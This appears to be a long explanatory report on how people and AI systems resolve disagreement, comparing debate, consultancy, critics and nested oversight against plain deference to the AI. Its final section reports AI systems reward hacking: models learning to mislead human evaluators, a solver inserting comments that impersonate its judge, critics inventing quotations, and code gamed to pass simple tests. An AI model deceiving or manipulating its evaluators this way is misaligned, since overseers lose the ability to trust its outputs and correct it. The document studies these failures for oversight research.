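If waiting does little harm, nobody has to settle the dispute immediately. In the Austin school bus incident, the car could have waited until the stop arms folded away, whatever the remote assistant answered. Waiting would have inconvenienced its passengers very little.

Warren and colleagues mention earlier follow-up as another way to use AI in screening, although they did not test it. It might help because, of the 2,400 women whose AI recall the arbitrators overruled, 80 (3.3%) had a cancer found between screenings or at the next one. That is about four times the rate among all the women in the study. Inviting the 2,400 back after one year instead of the usual three would mean about 30 extra examinations for each of those cancers, though some of the cancers might not be visible by then.

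Waiting fails when the harm grows quickly or when no new evidence will arrive. Someone also needs to be responsible for returning to the case, since otherwise the delay amounts to a decision to do nothing.

### Having the AI compare the two answers

An AI can set out where it and the reviewer differ, then let the reviewer decide again. Everett and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 70 US doctors, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. The doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases based on real patients. Two graders scored each answer on its diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing whether it came from a doctor or the AI.

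The AI was a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. In one group, 27 doctors saw its analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 doctors answered first, using only conventional resources, and then pasted their answers and the case into the system. In both groups, the AI could produce a table of the proposed diagnoses, showing who had suggested each one and commenting on the evidence. Doctors could question the AI before submitting a final answer.

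| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first and doctors who answered first both did significantly better than doctors without AI. The differences between these two groups, and between them and the AI alone, could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine percentage points higher than those who answered first.

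The "without AI" scores are for the first answers from doctors in the answer-first group, so we can see how their scores changed. On the final diagnosis and next steps, scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI therefore helped far more often than it hurt, but these figures don't show whether the doctors improved on the AI's answers.

The trial also can't isolate the effect of the comparison table, because every group that received the AI's answer also had access to one. The doctors did better than those in Goh and colleagues' earlier GPT-4 trial, which used the same cases. Everett and colleagues credit the custom design, but their participants also had more experience with AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

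The order of the answers had a more worrying effect on the AI. The AI was told to disregard the doctor's answer when forming its own, but in a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them first and 3% of the time when it hadn't. A doctor could easily have mistaken this overlap for independent confirmation. To keep real disagreements visible, an organisation should have the AI answer before it sees the doctor's opinion, and store both answers before anyone compares them.

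### Exchanging estimates until they agree

In 1976, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start from the same assumptions must agree on a probability if their estimates are *common knowledge*. This means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Their estimates must then match because each person's estimate is evidence of what that person has seen.

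For example, suppose a scan and a physical examination can each be positive or negative, and all four combinations are equally common. The chance of disease is 90% if both are positive, 50% if only the scan is, 30% if only the examination is, and 10% if neither is. An AI that has only the scan result, which is positive, reports 70%. The doctor's examination is also positive, which alone implies 60%. The doctor can work out from the AI's 70% that the scan was positive, and so reports 90%. The AI can then infer that the examination was positive and also report 90%. Averaging their first estimates would have given 65%.

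Real doctors and AI systems don't reason perfectly or start from identical assumptions. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces these requirements with a weaker one called *conversation calibration*. Among all the cases in which the doctor has just reported 60% and the AI replies with 80%, the disease should be present in 80%. The disease rate must also match the reply for every other pair of estimates, and when the doctor replies to the AI.

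If both parties meet this condition over enough cases, their estimates come within ε of each other in all but a fraction δ of cases, after at most about 1/(ε²δ) messages. Their final estimates in those cases also have a lower squared error than either party's first estimates. The number of messages is limited because, under conversation calibration, a reply that moves the estimate by ε reduces the expected squared error by ε², and the error can't fall below zero.

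The two parties need at most 1,000 messages to come within 10 percentage points of each other in 90% of cases. The limit falls to about 100 if they exchange recommended actions and each only has to agree that the other's choice is nearly as good as their own. The doctor and AI in the example needed only three.

This guarantee is stronger than those of the other rules because the result improves on the AI's own first estimate, but it depends on the person. Collina, Goel and colleagues provide an algorithm that makes any predictive model meet the condition with any partner, as long as the model learns the true answer after each case. No algorithm can make a doctor meet it, and the radiologists who gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight would probably fail. The method also assumes that both parties report their estimates in good faith. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration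 with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) avoids assumptions about how people update their beliefs, because it controls only the AI's side of the exchange. In that exchange, the two parties propose sets of possible answers.

Agreement doesn't guarantee that the parties have used everything they know. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, give an example in which two people each see a different coin toss and estimate the chance that the results differ. Both say 50%, so they agree at once, though together they could have worked out the answer. The paper proves a stronger guarantee for problems where, whenever the combined information is useful, at least one party can do slightly better than a constant guess from their own information. The coin example fails this condition because neither toss is useful alone.

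*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) tested such exchanges between AI models, without human participants. Two copies of a model each saw half of a maze and took turns suggesting the next move. For three of the four OpenAI models tested, sending probabilities worked no better than sending only the preferred move. The researchers then trained a small program on 100 other mazes to correct the probabilities before passing them on. After four rounds of messages, the models solved at least twice as many mazes with the corrected probabilities as with the uncorrected ones.

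Some of this gain came from a shortcut. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time. Just replacing suggestions to go up or left worked about as well as the full correction for GPT-5.4-nano, and slightly worse for GPT-5. Sending more information didn't solve the problem. When two copies of GPT-5.4-nano exchanged full written responses, they solved almost no mazes, although the model solved more than 85% when it could see the whole maze.

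## Oversight methods measured against plain deference

A scalable oversight method meant to make answers more accurate has to beat plain deference, not just help the judge. Few experiments have made that comparison, and several of the best-known experiments used a design that makes it impossible.

### How debate and consultancy work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. A typical experiment goes like this:

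1. The experimenter takes a question with two possible answers and gives one answer to each of two debaters, usually copies of the same AI model.
2. Each debater writes an opening argument, often without seeing the other's.
3. In later rounds, each debater replies to what the other has written.
4. A judge, who is a person or a weaker model, reads the transcript and picks an answer.

Debate relies on the idea that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If a debater makes a false claim, an equally able opponent can point it out, and the judge only has to check that claim instead of solving the whole problem.

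In *consultancy*, a single AI argues for an answer, and the judge can usually ask it questions. Researchers use it as a baseline to see what an opponent adds. In the standard version, the experimenter assigns the AI its answer, which is wrong half the time. In *open consultancy*, the AI chooses which answer to argue for. This is close to how people ordinarily use a chatbot: they ask a question, read the answer and decide whether to believe it.

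Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges were more accurate with debate than with standard consultancy. Zhang and colleagues, summarising that work, note that many of the errors with human consultants arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the experts and found that judges agreed more with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude from the early experiments that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, such as the text of a story that the judge hasn't read.

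Kenton and colleagues (2024) came closest to a comparison with deference, because they included open consultancy, in which the stronger model argues for the answer it prefers. According to *Confirmation bias*, their weak AI judges did no better overall when an opponent argued against the stronger model. The opponent improved the judges' accuracy when the stronger model's preferred answer was wrong, but reduced it when that answer was right.

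### Why an assigned answer hides the comparison

When an experiment is designed so that the AI consultant is wrong half the time, an overseer who accepts every answer will be 50% accurate, however capable the AI is. Beating that baseline is easy, and doing so doesn't show whether oversight would improve on deferring to an AI that is usually right.

Suppose judges accept 80% of a consultant's right answers and reject 40% of its wrong ones, so they are right 60% of the time in the standard experiment. Suppose also that with debate they are right 76% of the time, whichever answer the AI would have preferred. The table shows how the same judges would do with an AI that chooses its own answers and is right 90% of the time.

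| Method | Accuracy with assigned answers | Accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 60% | 76% |
| Debate | 76% | 76% |
| Plain deference | 50% | 90% |

Debate's lead of 16 points over consultancy disappears, and both methods are 14 points worse than deference.

Assigning answers gives researchers as many wrong answers as right ones, so they can study both kinds of mistake with equal precision. They could then reweight the results to match the AI's real accuracy, as the table does. But a model defending a wrong answer it would not have chosen may argue less convincingly than one defending its own mistake, so judges might catch fewer errors in practice than in the experiment.

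Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, also regard standard consultancy as a weak comparison, since debate may win only because hearing both sides beats hearing just the wrong side half the time. They reject plain deference as a standard too, using an imagined protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks its answer and the judge always believes it. With a weak judge and today's mostly truthful models, OpenTrust would score higher than any real oversight method despite providing no oversight. Their objection is right about safety, but someone who needs to know whether a method will make answers more accurate still has to compare the method with OpenTrust.

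### Two experiments that made the comparison

In two experiments that Recchia and colleagues ran for *Confirmation bias*, an AI was right 75% of the time, and the human judges knew only that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. The researchers wanted questions that the judges could barely answer without help.

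In the first experiment, 192 online workers each answered four questions, then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and answered again. They spent about seven minutes on each question. The instructions suggested ways to test the model, such as asking for its detailed reasoning or presenting each answer in a new conversation as a separate true-or-false question. Before the conversation began, half of the workers also read a one-round debate in which the model argued for both answers.

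| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Workers before talking to the model | 55% |
| Workers after talking to it | 71% |
| – shown arguments for both answers | 73% |
| – not shown them | 69% |
| Model alone | 75% |

The conversations helped the workers a lot, but accepting the model's first answer every time would have been significantly better. The four-point difference between the two groups could be due to chance, and so could the gap between the group that saw both arguments and the model alone.

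The workers were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong, a catch rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18% of its right answers. Their catch rate was about twice their rate of wrong rejections, but with an AI that is right three times out of four, it has to be more than three times as high to beat plain deference.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 successful conversations. In 20 of them, the model switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40, the workers drew out contradictions or combined what they learned from different questions. The workers' questioning in those 40 was real oversight, but it depends on the model contradicting itself, which a more capable or deceptive model may not do.

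In a comparison the researchers had not planned, reading arguments for both answers helped workers on the questions the model got wrong, with no matching loss on the questions it got right. But these workers gave less accurate probabilities than those who saw no arguments, because they had less confidence in a model that was usually right.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they gave a first opinion, read GPT-4's answer and reasons, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, which adds up to roughly 16 hours of research per person. Half also received a list of points to check that GPT-4 had written.

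Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while accepting every answer would have scored 75%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help, which may explain why the list didn't improve accuracy. Ten people who did the research without any AI were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers held the others back, but their results show that careful research could settle many of these questions.

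After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. One question asked which of two Lojban sentences best translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". Both sentences began with the same words for "At the funeral, I" but used different verbs. GPT-4's answer translated the shared opening before the verb, and the list of points included checking that opening. A participant who confirmed it was correct would have learned nothing about which sentence was right, but might well have trusted the answer more. Confidence in wrong answers also rose among later participants, even though they received $15 for every right answer.

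A judge can be biased in this way without seeing the AI's answer. Someone evaluating whether a powerful model is safe can guess that the model will call itself safe, and may start out half believing that it is. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend testing oversight methods on judges who already know or suspect what the AI would say.

### An earlier success, reconsidered

These results were surprising because Bowman and colleagues (2022) had found that people who talked to a language model outperformed both the model alone and unaided people. Their experiment used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY, which asks about long stories that participants had only five minutes to look through.

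Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the model had contributed to this success. If so, longer conversations should have produced better answers. Recchia and colleagues found the opposite when they reanalyzed the MMLU transcripts. People sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

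The likely explanation is that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy is sensible and beats plain deference as long as people know things the model doesn't. But it doesn't require them to tell good arguments from bad ones, and it stops working once the model knows everything they know. Recchia and colleagues chose obscure questions partly to prevent people from using this strategy.

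The evidence for this account is indirect, because hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more errors even if cross-examination helped. The account also doesn't explain the success on QuALITY, where conversation length made no difference and nobody could have known the answers beforehand. People may have contributed something else there, such as a better sense of where in a story to look.

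People without such an advantage in knowledge have also beaten a model, though a weak one. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people were less accurate than the small model Qwen2.5-7B when they answered mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam themselves. When they critiqued the model's answers, they were right 53% of the time and the model 46%. Overriding a model that is wrong more often than right helps even if the reviewer rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate. The result therefore shows that checking can be easier than solving, but it does not show that people could improve on a strong model.

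### Debate before human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with recent models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported exploratory research. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never flew will probably choose the second statement, which is false. The researchers recruited people so that about half began with a false belief of this kind.

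Each participant picked a statement, read a debate and picked again. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy condition, one copy argued for an assigned statement and the participant could question it. The human experiments produced 507 judgments across five conditions. Two further results come from regrouping debate readers' judgments as if they had voted.

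| Condition | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, single judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate significantly improved people's answers and consultancy did not, but it is less certain that debate works better than consultancy. The debate group began ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve, and it finished only nine points higher. With roughly 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, chance could explain a nine-point difference.

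All these gains are relative to what people believed beforehand. To tell whether debate beats deference, we would need to know how often Claude Opus 4.5 picks the true statement when someone simply asks it, and the paper's main results don't include that figure. They do include five models that the researchers chose as weaker than Opus 4.5, among them GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Before reading any debate, these models were right on between 85% and 93% of the statements. Someone who accepted the answers of any one of them would have been far more accurate than the human judges were after a debate, or than the best of the voting groups.

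The debates still moved people towards the truth without requiring them to trust either debater, which would matter if nobody knew whether the AI was honest. But if a model is known to be right 85% of the time on such questions, replacing its answers with these judges' verdicts would add about 27 errors per 100 questions.

Models fared worse than people as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Google's small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. These models already had most of the facts, so they had more room to be misled by a skilled argument for the false statement than to learn from the opposing one. The researchers wrote the statements themselves without having experts verify them,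 which adds some uncertainty to all the scores.

### Adding more judges

Voting helps because judges' mistakes partly cancel out. If judges are each right 57.6% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 61% of the time and a majority of seven 66%. Matching an AI that is right 85% of the time would take about 45 judges per question. In practice it would take more, because people who share a misconception tend to make the same mistake.

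Weighting votes by confidence helped slightly more. Across the human debate conditions, judges were right 61% of the time overall and 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Letting judges talk to each other did not improve accuracy. In groups of two to four people, accuracy was 63.0% after reading the debate and 62.2% after discussing it.

Deliberation sometimes made the AI panels less accurate. Carro and colleagues told some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a true belief about the topic and others to start from a false one, then had them deliberate in threes. When the panel had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels that didn't have to agree, a judge that alone held the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge that alone held the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to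 64.3% in panels of seven drawn from different models, but these panels also had varied personas, so the improvement may not have come from the mixture of models. Organisations that use AI judges should still be wary of counting several copies of one model as several opinions.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its own solution rather than an assigned answer. In the debate condition, a second strong model, the critic, says whether it agrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. The open consultancy condition is the same but has no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a computer could check.

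Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, by 14 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In the other two it made no detectable difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In one pairing where the critic did not help, judges had checked the solution themselves in 67–82% of their correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. The two conditions are a promising hypothesis, but five pairings are too few to establish them as a rule.

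The size of the benefit also depended on how accurate the judge was without the critic. For one pairing, simpler instructions to the judge halved the gain, from 14 points to about seven, and a stronger judge reduced it to three. In both cases the judge became more accurate on its own, while its accuracy with the critic hardly changed. The critic's opening statement alone produced the whole improvement, so the back-and-forth of the debate added nothing measurable.

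These judges beat a rule of accepting every solution, which scores badly on this scale because it never identifies a wrong one. But the critic was a second system to defer to, and in every successful pairing the judge scored within three points of it. An organisation that trusted the critic could have used its verdicts directly and lost almost nothing.

The same question arises for a method in which two AI advisers try to resolve their disagreement before a judge decides. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this method beat debate by an average of 6.3 percentage points with the weakest AI judge but did about three points worse with stronger ones. The paper attributes the gain to weak judges finding it easier to verify a consensus than to decide between two sophisticated arguments, but those judges may simply be accepting the consensus. Comparing their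 verdicts with the advisers' agreed answers would show whether the judges add anything.

### People working with an AI critic

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT, and tested it with human reviewers. To get errors with known locations, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe them. Other contractors from the same pool, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code, taking about 50 minutes per example.

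In OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Some contractors received its comments as a draft they could edit. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. A second reviewer preferred the assisted critiques to those of unassisted people more than 60% of the time.

Teams of people and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, but they reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. CriticGPT can also reduce its false alarms by writing shorter critiques, but it then misses more real problems. McAleese and colleagues report that the teams did better on this trade-off than the model could alone.

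This is one of the clearer examples of people improving on a stronger system, and it meets the earlier condition for a useful override. The reviewers only had to remove claims they could test by running the code. They couldn't find more bugs than the critic, but they could recognise some of its false claims. This doesn't settle whether a lower rate of false alarms is worth 50 minutes of an experienced programmer's time.

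### What happens as the gap widens

All of these experiments pair a judge with an AI that is somewhat more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens as the gap grows. They had many language models play games in which an overseer tries to stop or see through an opponent, and gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. Elo is the rating system used in chess. If the overseer's rating in the game is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

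1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

so a player rated 400 points higher wins ten times out of eleven. The researchers then fitted lines showing how each rating changes with a model's general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots.

They used these lines to estimate the chance of success for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Each step is easier than a single large one, but every step has to succeed, so five steps with a 90% chance each have a 59% chance together. The table gives their estimates of that chance, using the best number of steps, when the strongest model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

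| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two debaters argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The chances fall further as the gap grows. The 51.7% chance in Debate is by far the highest, but it is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. In the other three games, an overseer who accepted whatever the stronger AI did would almost always lose, so even a 10% chance is better than deference.

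In debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters did not become better at fooling them, which is encouraging. But the questions stayed equally hard. Recchia and colleagues point out that more capable judges may just have known more of the answers, in which case the trend is weak evidence about questions too hard for the judge. The estimates are also extrapolated from games in which researchers told models to act as opponents, and the code game's backdoors were often obvious to people.

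### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares the oversight method with the AI's own answers to the same questions, produced with the same search and other tools it has when it helps the judge. If the method uses more computing time, the AI should get that too. Elasky and colleagues tested the effect of extra computing time on their programming problems by adding a second independent consultant, but this did not close the gap with debate. If the method uses a critic or a panel of advisers, the test should also include simply accepting their verdict.

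The AI's mistakes should be ones it makes naturally. If researchers want more wrong answers, they can include more questions that the AI gets wrong, then report the catch rate and the false-override rate separately. Readers can then calculate the result for an AI of a given accuracy. Researchers should also measure how well judges do alone, and repeat the test with harder questions and stronger models, because a method that works only where people already know the answers will fail as those cases run out.

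Studies also have to be large. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and for every 100 questions its judges correct six errors and introduce four. Detecting this two-point gain with 80% probability takes about 2,000 questions. A smaller study could easily miss a useful method or show a gain that is only luck, especially if the researchers try many versions and report the best. Shi and colleagues tested rules for choosing between human and AI answers in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of assistance. They used the test questions themselves to pick the best rule for each combination, which inflates the results, but accuracy still averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or AI alone, whichever was better. A perfect rule would have raised accuracy from 65.3% for the AI alone to 78.0%.

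Some oversight methods have beaten plain deference. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, sending people only the cases on which the AI was unsure beat relying on the AI alone. But *Confirmation bias* reported in 2025 that no known published experiment had shown an oversight method beating open consultancy with human judges and a leading model of the time. Carro and colleagues' human experiments don't fill that gap, because their consultant argued for assigned answers instead of choosing its own.

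Accuracy should not be the only measure, as the OpenTrust example shows. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose also comparing how strongly a judge believes an AI when it argues for the truth and when it argues for a falsehood. If the figures are 80% and 60%, the AI does better by being truthful. Under plain deference both figures are 100%, so an AI trained on the judge's verdicts gains nothing by telling the truth.

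## What happens when a weaker judge's verdicts train the system

When a reviewer wrongly approves an answer, the harm is limited to that case unless developers also use the verdict to train the system. Training on it affects how the system answers later questions, including ones that nobody reviews. A judge too weak to correct a system's answers may still help to train it, but a blind spot that hardly matters when the judge reviews answers can ruin the training.

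### The training loop

Training on verdicts repeats four steps many thousands of times:

1. The system answers a question, often several times in different ways.
2. A judge reads each answer and gives a verdict.
3. Software turns the verdict into a number called the *reward*, such as 1 for approval and 0 for rejection.
4. An algorithm updates the system so that answers like the highly rewarded ones become more likely.

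People are too slow to judge every answer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers therefore collect a limited number of human verdicts, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as rewards. In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, a language model gives the verdicts instead. Both methods reward approval, so the system becomes more accurate only if the judge approves correct answers more often than wrong ones.

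### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict 30% of the time, at random. The judge approves 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so a system that is right with probability p earns an average reward of 0.3 + 0.4p. Being right more often still earns more. In the terms used earlier, the average reward is

(1 − catch rate) + p × (catch rate − false-override rate)

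where the false-override rate is now the share of right answers that the judge rejects. If the mistakes are random, the judge is useful for training whenever the catch rate is higher than the false-override rate, however accurate the system already is. Review sets a much higher bar. The reviewer who caught 40% of errors and spoiled 5% of right answers made a 90% accurate AI worse, but the same verdicts could still train it, because right answers would earn 0.35 more than wrong ones.

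Random mistakes do slow learning down. To tell apart two ways of answering, one right 45% of the time and the other 55%, the algorithm needs about six times as many verdicts from the judge with a 30% error rate as from a perfect judge.

Now suppose the same judge approves 90% of wrong answers that cite an impressive but irrelevant theorem. These bluffs earn an average reward of 0.90. The system's honest attempts are right 60% of the time and earn 0.54 on average, and even a system that was always right would earn only 0.70. The table starts with bluffs in 1% of answers and assumes that each round of training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its reward.

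| Round | Bluffs | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 59% | 0.54 |
| 5 | 12% | 53% | 0.58 |
| 9 | 50% | 30% | 0.72 |
| 15 | 96% | 3% | 0.88 |

The reward rises throughout while accuracy falls sharply. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, or judge hacking when the system exploits a judge's weakness. Testing the judge beforehand would not have revealed the danger, because the blind spot lowers the judge's accuracy on the system's original answers only from 70% to about 69%.

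Elasky and colleagues argue that wrong approvals do more damage in training than wrong rejections. A wrong approval rewards flawed reasoning, while a wrong rejection only withholds a reward from a good answer. That is a fair rule for random mistakes, but systematic wrong rejections also do harm. If a judge always rejects proofs that use an unfamiliar method, the system will stop using that method.

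### Learning more than the labels contain

Developers can also train a system to imitate a weaker judge's answers. Burns and colleagues (2023) found that a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels can become more accurate than the labels, a result they call *weak-to-strong generalization*.

For example, a weak model labels product reviews as favourable or unfavourable. It mislabels all the sarcastic ones, which make up 10% of the total, and a random 10% of the rest, so 81% of its labels are right. When a stronger model is trained on enough of these labels, the random errors largely cancel out because they follow no pattern it could learn. But if it learns the pattern in the sarcasm errors, it will be 90% accurate, better than its teacher but still wrong about every sarcastic review. It might avoid those errors by relying on what it has already learned about sarcasm, but the more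 closely training fits it to the labels, the more of those errors it will copy.

A fixed set of labels contains only the mistakes the judge has already made. When the judge's verdicts are used as rewards, the system's answers keep changing during training, and they can shift towards kinds of answers that the judge gets wrong but had rarely seen before.

### Answers that became more convincing

Researchers had long seen reward hacking in simple games and automatic scoring. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training could produce answers that mislead people. They used two small models, now several generations old. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

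The researchers trained the question-answering model with two rewards. One came from a model that predicted people's judgments of such arguments, and the other from a model of users' general preferences between chatbot replies. The programming model earned its reward when each program passed its two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

People then judged answers to 250 questions per task from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question. For the programs, ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

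| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the first reward, the evaluators' catch rate fell from 59% to 35%, and they were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The question-answering models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote less readable code that passed the evaluators' tests but failed harder ones.

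These evaluators had not supplied the rewards, so the models had learned tricks that worked on people as well as on the automatic substitute. A detection method that had been almost perfect at spotting planted faults did no better than chance on these models. The tight time limits probably made the evaluators easier to fool, so the size of the effect may not apply to careful experts. But large-scale training also relies on quick verdicts, because careful ones cost too much.

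Later work has found the same pattern with AI judges. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reports that when a language model trains on its own verdicts, with no correct answer to compare against, its answers can become more convincing without becoming more correct.

### Paying a critic to object

One remedy is to let a second AI criticize each answer before the judge gives a verdict. Elasky and colleagues' experiments on critics, described earlier, were meant to test this as a source of training rewards. In the three model pairings where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions it rejected stayed about the same. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal that added mathematics problems, reports that the critic helps only when the judge is above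 some threshold of ability. But the researchers scored the verdicts without training a model on them, so no model had the chance to adapt its answers to the judge.

In an earlier study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that judges became more accurate when models had been trained to win debates. But the debaters argued for assigned answers, so the experiment could not show whether debate training improves a model's own answers.

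Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested that in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems. The model solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge.

In the ordinary condition, the judge read each solution and voted on it eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate condition, a second copy of the model wrote a short critique before the judge voted. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. In a third condition, solutions were rewarded if they matched the known answer, to show what perfect verdicts would achieve.

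| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge's verdicts and perfect ones, though that is only about two percentage points. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, while with the judge alone it fell even as the reward kept rising. Without debate, the solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Developers could avoid the decline by stopping training at the peak, but they can't tell where it is on tasks without known answers, which are the tasks that need a judge.

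### When the critic exploits the judge

Critics get more reward when the judge rejects a solution, so they can learn to get correct answers rejected. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, critics wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, but it also left less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers add such restrictions.

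The limits did not make critics honest. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded and instead complained about skipped steps or ambiguous wording. When the researchers made the judge weaker, critics invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the weaker judge's verdicts more reliable and the solutions more accurate, although the solver wrote in capital letters and made its own accusations.

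Rewards also overrode instructions in the other direction. Solvers told to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems correctly instead, because right answers usually earned more. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a prompt is much easier to override than a habit learned in training.

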